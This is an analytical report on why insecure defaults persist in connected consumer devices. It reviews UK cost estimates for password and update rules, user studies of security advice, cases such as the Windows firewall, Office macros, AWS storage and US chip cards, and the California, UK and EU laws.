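In 2021 DCMS estimated the costs and benefits over ten years of three policies: a voluntary label, a compulsory label showing whether a product met a basic security standard, and a law requiring every product to meet that standard. In each case the standard required no universal default passwords, a way to report flaws, and a stated minimum period for updates. The last two rows below are calculated from DCMS's figures.

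| | Voluntary label | Compulsory label | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit, central estimate | £3.7m | £1,055.0m | £6,807.5m |
| Range | −£28.4m to £140.1m | −£446.3m to £6,435.2m | £379.4m to £16,431.5m |
| Benefits | £28.3m | £1,197.5m | £7,019.5m |
| Costs | £24.6m | £142.5m | £212m |
| Safer products in use in 2031 because of the policy | 0.59m | 28.9m | 171m |
| Benefit for each £1 of cost | £1.15 | £8.40 | £33 |
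| Cut in attacks needed to cover the costs | 43% | 6% | 1.5% |

DCMS calculated the benefits by multiplying the number of safer products in use by the yearly chance of an attack on a product (4.4 percent), the chance that an attack does damage (55 percent for consumers), the share of attacks that the standard would prevent (50 percent) and the average cost of an attack (£406). Only the number of safer products differs between the three policies, so it determines the ranking.

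DCMS assumed that 1.8 percent of new products would have the voluntary label, because three of 170 UK manufacturers had publicly committed to the government's code of practice. This is a share of companies, not sales, so the share of products could be much higher if the three were large firms. DCMS kept the figure at 1.8 percent for ten years because it assumed that only makers who already met the standard would apply. The estimate therefore leaves out the label's main intended effect, which is to give other makers a reason to improve. For the compulsory label, by contrast, DCMS assumed that the share of products meeting the standard would rise from 25 percent in 2023 to 90 percent in 2026. It had no data for this either and called the rate highly uncertain.

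DCMS then multiplied these shares by the proportion of buyers whom a label would influence, which it assumed would start at 10 percent and rise by one percentage point a year. It based this on research that found food labels led between 10 and 25 percent of shoppers to make healthier choices. In a survey, 51 percent of people had said they would consider switching to a brand with a security label, but DCMS used that figure only in its optimistic case, which was a sensible way to allow for the gap between what people say and what they do.

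The multiplication itself is a mistake because it counts buyers as protected only if the label influenced them. If every new product met the standard and had the voluntary label, the formula would give benefits of about £1.6 billion, less than a quarter of the figure for the minimum standard, even though people would own the same products in both cases. The error matters most for the compulsory label. If 90 percent of products met the standard, nine in ten buyers would get a safe one whether or not they read the label, but the formula counts fewer than one in five of those buyers. On DCMS's assumptions, the estimated benefits of a compulsory label should have been much closer to those of the minimum standard.

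The assumed 50 percent cut in attacks does not affect the ranking, but it accounts for much of the size of the benefits. DCMS had no data to support the 50 percent figure. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, considered it reasonable but said that no quantifiable evidence existed on crime specific to connected devices. But the Regulatory Policy Committee, the independent body that reviews the evidence for proposed UK regulations, wrote in *Product Safety and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Bill* (2022) that the assumed reductions "do not appear to be supported by evidence".

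The 4.4 percent chance of attack is at least as doubtful. DCMS took every cyber crime recorded by the crime survey for England and Wales, about three million in a year, and divided the total by the number of connected products. More than two thirds of those crimes were frauds, many of which may have had nothing to do with an insecure device. Even if the standard had prevented every cyber crime except the frauds, the total would have fallen by only 31 percent. But the security centre thought 4.4 percent might be too low, because many owners never notice an attack. The published steps for the minimum standard also don't match the published total, since they multiply out to about £4.1 billion before discounting and DCMS printed £8.0 billion.

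The case for a minimum standard holds despite most of these problems, because its costs are small relative to the claimed benefits. The standard would cover its costs by preventing 1.5 percent of attacks, or about 3 percent if the benefits are half as large as claimed. If only a tenth of the recorded crimes involved connected products, it would have to prevent between 15 and 30 percent, which is no longer a small share. The voluntary label would have to prevent 43 percent even on the published figures. DCMS expected three manufacturers to use the label, and almost all of its cost is the time that shop staff, including those in 11,200 charity shops, would spend reading about it.

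The committee advised DCMS in 2019 to ask how many attacks a policy would have to prevent to pay for itself, instead of guessing how many it would prevent. DCMS added that calculation in 2021 but kept the guess in its headline figures. In the 2023 assessment for the detailed regulations, DCMS dropped the estimated benefits, and the net value of the minimum standard fell from £6.8 billion to minus £193.2 million. The committee considered the new approach more robust. The figure is negative because it includes the costs and leaves out every benefit, so it does not show that the policy would do harm.

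The 2021 figures exclude the harm that botnets do to people other than the device's owner, because DCMS could not predict it well enough to give it a monetary value. The figures probably understate the advantage of a minimum standard over either label, since better-informed buyers do little about flaws that harm only other people.

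## Why the convenient setting ships and stays

Even buyers who care about security want a camera that works within minutes of unboxing. A universal default password helps because the owner can copy the login from the manual, support staff can give every caller the same login, and an installer can set up fifty cameras without keeping a list of passwords. Once the camera works, its owner has little reason to open the settings again.

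### What an open setting saves the seller

People often say that shared passwords save sellers money, but there are few figures. *CISA Urges Tech Sector to Move Beyond Default Passwords*, from the security company Bitdefender, describes them as important for streamlining manufacturing and deployment but gives no figure.

RSM UK Consulting's *Evidencing the Cost of the UK Government's Proposed Regulatory Interventions* (2020), a survey of 22 manufacturers for DCMS, is the main attempt to estimate the cost of the fix. Seventeen answered the question about default passwords, and only one still used any, on at most a tenth of its products. That firm could not estimate the cost of a redesign but expected to absorb it and keep all its products on sale. A few firms that had already made the change said they had treated it as a normal cost of business.

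RSM called the cost "not significant" and put it at 0.01 percent of turnover from connected products, compared with 0.21 percent for publishing a minimum update period. The source of the 0.01 percent is unclear, since the one affected firm gave no estimate. RSM also warned that firms with default passwords had a reason to skip the question.

Official cost estimates for whole regimes give a rough ceiling. DCMS expected the UK's rules on passwords, flaw reporting and updates to cost businesses £21.8 million a year. The Australian government estimated that its smart device standards would cost A$49.5 million over ten years, or 0.2 percent of expected sales (Office of Impact Analysis, 2023).

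A seller may worry more about returned products, which DCMS left out when it costed the password rule. Electronics360's *Smart device adoption grows but setup stumps 52% of users* (2025) cites a finding by the market research firm Parks Associates that 52 percent of Americans who install smart devices themselves report trouble with set-up or connection. In Parks Associates' *36% of CE and Smart Home Product Returns Due to Setup, Installation*, 36 percent of households that had returned such products blamed difficulty with set-up, installation or use. In another Parks Associates survey, 22 percent of smart home owners who had returned a device blamed trouble configuring its settings.

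None of these surveys isolates the effect of passwords. Parks Associates' *Difficulty setting up smart home devices is a significant driver* also reports that returning a product is one of the least common reactions to a problem. But even a small effect would matter. If each return cost the seller £10, one extra return for every hundred cameras sold would cost 10 pence a camera, more than the rough estimate of six pence for removing the shared password.

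Whether a secure default causes extra returns probably depends on its design. A password on a label takes no longer to type than one in a manual. Making the owner invent a password adds a step, and making them confirm it by email adds another.

Speed to market is a better reason for leaving an existing product unchanged than for designing a new one badly. The manufacturers in RSM's survey took about 18 months on average to develop a product, and 17 of the 18 that described their foreign suppliers had at least one in China. Contracts with foreign suppliers averaged 31 months, although only three firms gave a figure. A brand that buys a finished camera with a shared login may therefore have to wait for the next model or contract to remove that login.

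Most security work has to happen early in a device's life, while the manufacturer controls it. In *Best Practices for IoT Security*, Bellman and van Oorschot (2020) sorted 1,014 published recommendations and found that about 70 percent concerned those early stages. They also found that 91 percent stated a goal without the steps to reach it, which might excuse a small firm that did not know where to start. It would not excuse a shared password, because they give "no default passwords" as an example of a goal that makes the necessary action clear.

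Devices without a screen or keypad are harder to secure because the owner has nowhere to type a new password. CISA suggests giving each unit a different password, using a set-up password that expires, or requiring physical access to the device during set-up. It accepts that product constraints sometimes rule these options out.

Until April 2022, every installation of the operating system for Raspberry Pi's small, cheap computers had a user called "pi" with the password "raspberry". A set-up program asked owners to change the password, but they could cancel the program. That month's update removed the default user, partly because some countries were preparing to ban default logins, and made the set-up program compulsory (Raspberry Pi, 2022). For machines without a screen, it let owners put a username and password on the memory card before first use. The change required extra software and made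 owners do more before they could start.

### Why owners leave settings alone

People tend to keep defaults even when changing them is easy. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42 percent chose to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82 percent did. With no default, 79 percent did, so many people in the first group had probably kept an answer they would not have chosen.

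The effect also appears when real money is involved. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension savings plan automatically. They reported that 86 percent of those employees took part, compared with 49 percent of people hired the year before, who had to sign up. Many also kept the default contribution rate and fund, which few earlier employees had picked.

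People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, they read it as a recommendation, or they do not notice they have a choice. Johnson and Goldstein's participants could see the choice and change the answer with a click, but a camera owner has to know the password exists and then find the setting. This helps explain why Cui and Stolfo found so few changed passwords.

Governments have responded mainly with advice. In *Easier Said Than Done*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2023) compared the advice the UK, the US and the Netherlands give the public and found that all three recommend changing the default password to a strong one, using different passwords for different devices, installing updates, and turning on automatic updates. They then searched manuals, manufacturers' websites, videos and search results for 40 popular devices.

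They could not apply all four recommendations to any of the 40 devices. For 36 devices, the material explained at most two, usually the ones about updates. No source showed how to replace a default password with one that met the official definition of strong. On two smart televisions, the "default password" was a four-digit parental code, and changing it would not stop an attacker on the internet.

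### The Delft experiment

In August 2026 the same team, at Delft University of Technology, reported a study of people trying to follow such advice on real devices. For *Am I Just Dumb?* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2026), they recruited 28 people aged 24 to 75 and gave them two printed cards based on government campaigns. One card asked them to change the device's default password, which it described as simple, publicly known and easy to find online. The other asked them to check for updates.

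Each participant tried both cards on three of six devices from Amazon's bestseller lists, for a total of 168 sessions, half of them about passwords. They had about ten minutes per task and could use the apps, the manuals and the internet. The researchers told them beforehand that a setting might not apply to a device or might be impossible to find. Participants thought aloud and stopped just before making the change.

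The researchers had searched the devices and their documentation for a shared factory password and found none. Each printer had its own PIN, on a label inside the cartridge door. The camera had an optional local account, which was off until the owner created a login for it. The table shows how far the 84 password sessions got.

| Device | No password setting | Account password only | Password on the device | Average time |
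|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meross smart plug | 4 | 12 | 0 | 4:43 |
| SwitchBot hygrometer | 1 | 13 | 0 | 2:46 |
| Arlo doorbell chime | 2 | 12 | 0 | 4:01 |
| Amazon Echo Dot speaker | 13 | 1 | 0 | 9:57 |
| HP DeskJet printer | 9 | 3 | 1 | 7:49 |
| TP-Link Tapo camera | 4 | 9 | 0 | 6:10 |
| All devices | 33 | 50 | 1 | 5:51 |

The owner chooses an account password for the manufacturer's online service, and changing it does not change a factory login on the device itself. Yet in 49 of the 50 sessions that ended at an account password, the participant believed they had followed the advice, and in the other they were unsure. In the only session that reached a password on the device, it was the printer's PIN, which was already unique, so changing it would not have brought the benefit described on the card.

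No participant concluded that a device might not have the password they were looking for. One asked the Echo Dot to change its password, was told that it did not support that, and kept searching, spending more than 14 minutes in total. Participants consulted support material in 40 password sessions, but it rarely helped. In 21 sessions they found no route to any password setting, and in 15 they found only the route to the account password.

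Half of the participants blamed themselves, including the one whose question gave the paper its title. They had done about as well as the others, since 13 of the 14 people in each group reached an account password at least once. The participant who found the printer's PIN also blamed themselves.

Participants did better with the update card, which listed steps. In 38 of 84 sessions they found out whether the device's own software was current, and in 27 they found no update. In the other 19 they updated only the phone app and believed they had updated the device. The interfaces called the device's software "firmware", a word that was not on the card. One participant avoided anything with that label for fear of breaking something.

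The study was small, took place in a laboratory and drew mostly on well-educated people, 20 of whom had used smart devices before. Five of the six devices had English-language interfaces, although the participants worked in Dutch. The study also cannot show how many people would change a shared factory password, because none of the devices seems to have had one.

It does show that general advice can do harm. Sessions in which people found no password setting lasted 9 minutes 47 seconds on average. If a million owners did the same, they would spend about 163,000 hours looking for something that may not exist. Advice could also lead the owner of an old camera, such as those Mirai attacked, to change the wrong password and feel safe.

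The team suggests that manufacturers state whether a device has the feature that each common piece of advice refers to. It also suggests removing the task altogether. In six update sessions the device updated itself or displayed a message that updates were automatic, and each time the participant was certain, and correct, that they had followed the advice. In three other sessions the participant reached the right screen but could not tell whether the device was up to date. These numbers are too small to prove that automatic updating made the difference.

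### Advice about a specific device

Advice about a known fault on a particular device works better. Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues (*Am I Infected?*, 2025) ran a free Japanese web service that scans a user's internet connection for insecure or infected devices and recommends a fix. Over 27 months, 114,747 people used it, and it warned 417 of them about a vulnerable device and 171 about an infection.

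Of the 417 people with a vulnerable device, 151 scanned again and 75 had improved. Of the 171 with an infection, 67 scanned again and 59 had improved. The confirmed improvement rates were therefore 18 percent and 35 percent. The real rates are probably higher, since some people may have fixed the problem without scanning again. But the infection figure may overstate how well the advice worked, because restarting a device clears malware like Mirai without fixing the vulnerability that let it in.

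In a follow-up survey of users who had sought out a security check but whose repairs could not be confirmed, 30 percent of those who had not tried to fix the problem did not know how. Some mentioned the cost when advised to buy a new device. Good advice can reduce the number of vulnerable devices already in homes, but it reaches only the owners who ask for it, while a secure default protects every unit sold.

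### What a secure default costs its users

A unique default password can lock out the owner as well as an attacker. An owner who forgets a shared password can look it up, but one who forgets a unique password has to find the label or reset the device and set it up again. The printer in the Delft study had a secure default PIN of this kind, and in 12 of 13 sessions people failed to reach the password setting it opens.

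Readers' comments on Raspberry Pi's announcement describe problems with the change. A teacher whose 35 students were setting up machines without screens reported many failures. Someone who had a mouse but apparently no keyboard spent three days looking for a way to log in. Another reader warned that a mistake in the file holding the username and encrypted password meant starting over. A Raspberry Pi employee replied that the change could not break anything, because owners could still enter the old login. These cases suggest that the change was hard on beginners and people with little equipment, but they do not show how common lock-outs were, because people with problems are more likely to comment.

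Other owners may not be able to read the small print on a label, or to climb a ladder to reach a device that requires physical access at set-up. Manufacturers can find many of these problems before launch. CISA recommends field tests of how customers use a product, and says manufacturers should make the secure route the easiest one.

The total effort a secure default requires also depends on how many people need what it blocks. Suppose five owners in every hundred want to reach their camera from outside the home, and changing the setting takes ten minutes. If remote access starts off, those five spend 50 minutes between them. If it starts on, the other 95 would need 950 minutes to turn it off, and most of them never will. Likewise, on TP-Link's camera in the Delft study, only people who want local streaming have to create a login for it. If a manufacturer blocks a function that nearly everyone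 uses, nearly everyone has to change the setting, and the manufacturer should expect complaints and workarounds.

### When people switch protection off

Web browsers provide some of the best evidence on how often people override a safe default. A browser that detects a dangerous page blocks it and shows a warning, which the user can click through. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million such warnings. Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of the warnings about malware and fake websites, and Chrome users about a quarter.

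People were less cautious when the browser warned that it could not verify a connection was secure. Firefox users continued past a third of these warnings, and Chrome users continued past 70 percent of them. Akhawe and Felt concluded that a warning's design can strongly affect what people do. False alarms probably matter too, because these warnings often appear on harmless sites with a configuration error, and people who see many false alarms learn to ignore the warnings.

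So most people leave a safe default in place when the danger seems real, but many override it when it blocks something they consider safe. Owners do much worse with open defaults, though browser clicks are only a rough guide to what people do with a camera.

Sometimes people use a less secure setting because another product requires it. In their 2023 study, van Harten and colleagues found that an Anova smart oven and a Withings smart scale could connect only to Wi-Fi networks whose passwords had no special characters. An owner with a stronger password had to weaken the whole house's password to get the oven online. Better advice would not have helped, because the oven's manufacturer required the less secure password.

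Manufacturers also decide how far an owner can undo a secure default. Raspberry Pi warns people who enter the old default username and password, "pi" and "raspberry", at set-up but accepts the login anyway. Its stated reason, that some software might need the "pi" user, justifies allowing the old username but not the old password.

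## Flaws that companies fixed without a law, and flaws they did not

Raspberry Pi removed its shared login partly because some governments were about to ban such logins. Other companies have changed risky defaults when no law required it, including Microsoft in Windows and then Office, and Amazon in its cloud storage. The American card networks got millions of shops to replace equipment that accepted easily copied cards. These cases count against the claim that only regulation leads to secure defaults, although some of the fixes were very slow and some worked less well than the companies' figures suggest.

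### The Windows firewall

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 with a built-in firewall, which blocks unrequested connections from other computers, turned off by default. According to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*, many users never noticed it. For those who turned it on, it also blocked ordinary tasks such as sharing a printer, unless they knew how to add an exception manually.

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. It infected unpatched computers without their owners doing anything. Owners of infected XP computers already had a firewall that would have stopped the worm.

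Within days, Microsoft said that new copies of XP would come with the firewall on. *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003) quotes Microsoft's director of security strategy, Steven Lipner, who thought leaving it off was "probably the right decision when we shipped XP". Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of the company, wrote that Microsoft had never changed the defaults of a product already on sale.

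Existing owners got the change a year later in Service Pack 2, a large update to XP. Some programs stopped working properly because the firewall blocked connections they needed. Virus Bulletin (2004) noted that these included several antivirus and firewall products, whose makers had had months to test them against the new version.

Infections fell sharply on updated computers. In late 2005, Microsoft's removal tool was still deleting at least 500 copies of Blaster a day. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that 79 percent of the removals were from the original version of XP, 21 percent from Service Pack 1 and almost none from Service Pack 2. Microsoft later reported that the infection rate of its next system, Vista, was 60.5 percent lower than that of XP with Service Pack 2 and 91.5 percent lower than that of XP with no service pack. These figures imply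 that computers with Service Pack 2 had an infection rate about 78 percent lower than computers with the original XP.

The firewall does not explain the whole drop. Service Pack 2 made many other security changes, and people who install updates are probably more careful in other ways. But the drop is large, and Microsoft's engineers named the firewall as one of the main reasons.

Reinstalling Windows from the original discs also restored the old, unprotected default. Jason Garms of Microsoft thought most of the daily removals were reinfections that happened this way.

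### Macros in Office documents

A macro is a small program inside a document that automates a task. Criminals have used macros to install malware since the last century, according to the security firm Sophos. Office began asking users before running a macro, but attackers then put instructions for enabling macros in the document itself. Sophos describes files that gave a believable reason for enabling macros and had an arrow pointing at the button.

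In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. It temporarily withdrew the change because of user feedback, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*, and restored it on July 27. Someone who opens such a file now sees a warning with a link to an explanation. Microsoft made the change because macros are a common way to deploy malware and ransomware, according to its *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, and they had been for years.

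The best-known measure of the effect comes from the email security company Proofpoint, which found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022 (Mello, 2022, *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action*). The lasting block began a month after that period ended, so much of the fall must have come from attackers preparing for the change, from the short-lived first version of the block, or from Microsoft's separate decision to disable an older type of Excel macro.

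Attackers also switched methods. The Stack reports that Proofpoint saw a 175 percent rise in other attachments that get around the block, such as disk images and Windows shortcuts. If both figures cover the same period, the combined total fell only if attackers had previously used macros more than about 2.7 times as often as these other formats. Even if the total did not fall, the block made attacks harder for criminals who had relied on macros for two decades.

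### Public storage at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out storage in units called buckets. Buckets had always been private by default, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*, although people often describe a 2023 change as making them so. Customers could still expose a bucket by mistake when they wrote the rules on who could read it. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that breaches involving public cloud storage go back more than 15 years.

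In 2018 AWS added Block Public Access, an additional setting that rejects any attempt to open a storage bucket to the public. By 2022 the setting was on by default for buckets that customers created through the AWS website, but not for those their software created. That December AWS said it would turn the setting on for every new bucket, and did so in April 2023 (AWS (2023)). Customers had almost four months to adjust their software, and anyone who needs a public bucket can turn the setting off with one command.

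*State of Cloud Security* (2024), a report on cloud accounts belonging to customers of the monitoring company Datadog, found that 79 percent of buckets had the lock, up from 73 percent a year earlier. But 1.48 percent were effectively public, almost unchanged from 1.5 percent. The change applied only to new buckets, so older mistakes remained. The public share also includes buckets that are public on purpose, such as those that hold a website's images.

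Microsoft made a similar change to its Azure storage in November 2023, and the share of public containers among Datadog's customers fell from 5 percent to 2.6 percent in a year. New private containers alone would explain this only if the total number of containers grew by about 90 percent. It seems more likely that some owners also closed old public containers, or that the mix of Datadog's customers changed.

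AWS has been slower to act on a defect in its virtual servers. A program on a server can ask an internal service for login credentials, and attackers can trick some programs into passing them on. AWS offers a safer version of the service, but in 2024 only 32 percent of servers enforced it. Another measure shows that 70 percent had used only the safer version for two weeks and could have enforced it without losing any function. Google and Microsoft already enforced similar protection by default. AWS may have been reluctant to break customers' older software. Among servers launched in the previous two weeks, 42 percent enforced the safer version, compared with 10 percent of those more than a year old.

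Microsoft also still ships convenient default settings, such as permanent access keys that Azure generates when it creates an AI service, although leaked keys of this kind are among the most common causes of cloud breaches. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 97 percent of organisations using these services keep this default.

### Chip cards and the cost of fraud

A magnetic stripe gives a shop the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working card. A chip creates a new code for each payment, which makes copying nearly useless. Many countries moved to chips in the 2000s, often because of government initiatives or mandates. The United States moved later, and the card networks led the change by rewriting their rules on who pays for fraud.

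Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City explains that until October 2015, the bank that had issued a card generally bore the loss from fraud in shops. After that, the shop bore the loss if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no chip reader. In every other case the bank still paid.

Chips and chip readers are useful only together, so banks and shops could each have waited for the other to act first. Under the new rule, a bank gained from issuing chip cards whatever the shops did. If a shop had a reader, the chip stopped counterfeit fraud, and if it did not, the shop paid for the fraud. Once banks had issued the cards, shops had a reason to buy readers. The networks announced the date three to four years in advance, so everyone knew when shops without readers would start paying.

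Visa (2019) counted 392,000 American shop locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019. By 2022, chips handled nearly 90 percent of in-person spending on credit and ordinary debit cards, up from less than 5 percent in 2015.

The effect on fraud is harder to judge. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud was 87 percent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 at shops that had fully switched to chips, and 62 percent lower across all shops. Hayashi's figures for debit cards are much less favourable. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but was back at 9.1 cents in 2021. On the smaller networks that grew out of cash machines, it rose from 3.2 cents to 4.4 and then fell to 1.7.

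The two sets of figures may both be right, because Visa's include credit cards and stop in 2019. Hayashi suggests that part of the later rise came from criminals who stole card data with hidden readers and put it on cards with deliberately damaged chips. A terminal that cannot read the chip may accept the magnetic stripe instead. The card networks had kept the less secure stripe for convenience, which left criminals a way to commit fraud.

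American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* reports that card networks moved fuel stations' EMV deadline from 2017 to 2020 because converting the pumps was slow and expensive. Fuel pumps are among the places where criminals hide card readers.

Some fraud moved online, where a chip does not help. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Chips probably did not cause all of that increase, because people were also shopping online more.

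American networks could also have required a PIN with the chip, as many other countries did. In 2015, fraud on in-person payments and cash withdrawals cost 3.99 cents per $100 with a PIN and 12.78 cents without one (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*). Visa, Mastercard and similar networks required a signature instead, then dropped that requirement in 2018. On these networks, fraud with lost or stolen debit cards almost tripled between 2015 and 2021. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was around 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021, far below both American figures for 2015.

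The American card industry therefore fixed a known defect without a mandate when it switched to chips, but the fix was late and incomplete. It also depended on older regulation, which caps cardholders' losses from unauthorised debit payments at $50 if they report a missing card within two business days. Banks and shops had to bear most of the remaining losses, which gave the industry a reason to act.

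### Codes and pledges

The UK tried to get device makers to act voluntarily before it legislated. In 2016 the government set a goal that most new online products would be secure by default by 2021. It consulted more than 100 organisations for over a year, and published a draft code of practice in March 2018 and a final version that October. The first three of the code's 13 guidelines, on passwords, flaw reporting and updates, later became the basis of the minimum standard whose costs DCMS estimated.

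None of this was compulsory. The government said it would consider a law after reviewing progress during 2018, according to ITPro's *IoT vendors urged to ditch devices' default passwords and improve security*. The government's review had already found that companies struggled to justify spending on security when their priority was to reach the market quickly.

By 2021 only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code, and DCMS did not expect many more. Pledges are a poor measure of what companies sell, though. Even before any UK law required it, about nine in ten of the products that Which? tested had no default password. There is no matching figure from before the code, so it is impossible to tell whether the code helped.

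Most manufacturers had dealt with the defect that had received years of bad publicity, but few had met the code's other two priorities. DCMS estimated from the same tests that only 0.27 percent of products met all three.

The American pledge attracted far more companies. CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge in 2024 with 68 software companies. CISA later counted more than 250, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* puts the number at 367 in 2026. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists the seven goals:

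- wider use of multi-factor authentication
- no default passwords
- the removal of whole classes of flaw
- faster installation of security patches by customers
- a published policy for reporting flaws
- fuller data in reports on flaws
- better information for customers about break-ins

Signing the pledge commits a company only to a good-faith effort. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* notes that the goals are not legally binding and that CISA can do little if a company picks the easy ones. The pledge does not cover hardware, such as the cameras and routers that Mirai attacked, although makers may report progress on hardware too.

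Six months after the launch of CISA's Secure by Design pledge, companies told The Record that they had made significant improvements. Jack Cable, who worked on the pledge at CISA, argued that it let companies make small improvements faster. But officials told The Record that they would not remove signers that fell behind. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the companies' own accounts and states that the agency endorses none of them.

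The growth from 68 to 367 signers shows that the pledge is popular, but not that it works. Some of the improvements are probably real, but companies that were already planning them had the most reason to sign. Measuring the pledge's effect would require comparing signers with similar companies that did not sign.

### Why a firm may wait for its rivals

A company may refuse to fix a flaw even when it would be better off if the whole industry fixed it. Suppose two makers each sell 100,000 cameras a year at a profit of £5 each. A secure default costs 10 pence a camera and adds a step to the set-up. If only one maker adopts it, 5,000 of its buyers switch to the rival's simpler camera. Each maker that keeps the flaw also costs both firms £15,000 a year in expected sales, because news of hijacked cameras puts people off all brands. The yearly profits are:

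| | Maker B fixes the flaw | Maker B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Maker A fixes the flaw | A £490,000, B £490,000 | A £450,500, B £510,000 |
| Maker A waits | A £510,000, B £450,500 | A £470,000, B £470,000 |

Makers A and B each earn more by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore wait and earn £470,000 each, although each would earn £490,000 if both fixed the flaw. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, one airline's commitment to screening leads the other to commit too, but here a maker that fixes the flaw first loses customers without leading the other to follow. An unenforced pledge does not help, since each maker does best by signing it and changing nothing. A rule that binds both makers removes the problem because buyers who dislike the extra step cannot switch to a maker without it.

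The lost buyers matter much more than the 10 pence. If fewer than about 1,000 buyers would switch, each maker would gain by fixing the flaw whatever the other did. A password printed on a label should drive few buyers away, which may explain why most makers had dropped shared passwords before the UK acted. Waiting better explains why makers hold back safer defaults that get in the customer's way, such as a firewall that blocks the printer.

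This explanation also tells us less about Microsoft. Few people would have given up Windows because of a firewall, so Microsoft could absorb the complaints and had little to gain from waiting for others. It still took more than 20 years to block macros and retreated once when customers objected, so customers can delay a fix without leaving.

### What separates the two groups

These cases differ in who bore the loss, how many companies had to act, whether they could change products already in use, and whether somebody could impose the fix on everyone else.

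| Case | Who bore the loss | Who had to act | Products already in use | Who could impose the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows firewall | Microsoft's customers | One company | Changed by an update | Microsoft |
| Office macros | Microsoft's customers | One company | Changed by an update | Microsoft |
| Amazon storage | Amazon's customers and people whose data leaked | One company, with a few large rivals | Left alone | Amazon |
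| Payment cards | Banks, then shops without chip readers | Thousands of banks and millions of shops | Replaced over several years | The card networks |
| Connected devices in the UK | Owners and outsiders | 170 UK makers and many abroad | Often impossible to update | Nobody |

These few well-known examples cannot prove which condition matters most, but they rule out some simple answers. Harm to a company's own customers is not enough to produce a quick fix, because macros harmed Office users for two decades. A company also doesn't need to be able to update products already in use, since the card networks fixed their flaw without being able to add chips to old cards.

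A gatekeeper that can set terms for all the other companies seems to help most. Microsoft and Amazon controlled their own products, so they needed nobody's agreement. The card networks did not control the banks or shops, but both needed access to the networks and had to accept their rules. The networks also created financial pressure to upgrade by moving fraud losses onto whoever had not done so. Camera makers lack that pressure when attackers use their products against outsiders.

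A company that can impose a fix still has its own interests to protect, so it chooses the version that burdens its customers least. The card networks required chips but not PINs, and gave fuel stations five extra years. AWS blocked public access to new buckets by default but left existing ones to their owners, probably because closing those that customers had made public on purpose would have broken websites.

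How long an old flaw survives after the default changes depends on whether existing products can be updated. Windows owners could install Service Pack 2, but many of the recorders that Mirai hijacked apparently had to be replaced. Small makers that sell hardware they buy from suppliers meet almost none of the conditions, and their products are probably over-represented among those that still had a default password.

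Large retailers already decide what millions of people can buy, and they could refuse to stock connected devices with known defects. But a shop that refuses a cheap camera may lose the sale to another shop, so retailers have the same reason to wait as manufacturers. A law that gives every seller the same duty removes that reason, and DCMS planned to put duties on retailers as well as manufacturers.

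## What the California, UK and EU rules require

Shops in the UK have legal duties when they sell insecure devices, and shops in the EU will from December 2027, but shops in California have none. The UK explicitly bans shared factory passwords, California treats a unique password as one way to meet a broader duty, and the EU requires a secure default configuration without mentioning passwords.

| | California | UK | EU |
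|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB-327 | PSTI Act and its 2023 Regulations | Cyber Resilience Act |
| In force | January 2020 | April 2024 | Reporting from September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
| Passwords | A unique or owner-set password counts as reasonable security | Every password must be unique to the unit or set by the owner | Not named |
| Who has duties | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, importers and shops | Manufacturers, importers and shops |
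| Proof | None | The manufacturer's own signed statement | Self-assessment, or an outside assessor for riskier products |
| Highest fine | None stated | £10m or 4% of worldwide revenue | €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

### California's duty of reasonable security

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), usually called SB-327, requires manufacturers to give each connected device one or more "reasonable" security features. These features must suit the device's function and the information it handles, and must be designed to protect the device and that information from unauthorised access or changes. The governor signed the bill on September 28, 2018, and it took effect on January 1, 2020.

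SB-327 is more specific about devices that accept logins from outside the local network, which are the ones Mirai could reach. Such a device has a reasonable security feature if either of these is true:

- Each unit comes with its own factory password.
- The device makes its user create a new login before it grants access for the first time.

This clause describes what is enough but does not ban everything else. A manufacturer that kept a shared password could still argue that another feature, such as a button the owner must press before a login works, made the device reasonably secure. A prosecutor would then have to persuade a court that the button was not reasonable protection, whereas under a ban the prosecutor would only have to show that the units shared a password. The clause also leaves out devices whose login works only inside the home. The general duty still covers those devices,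 but SB-327 does not specify what that duty requires for their passwords.

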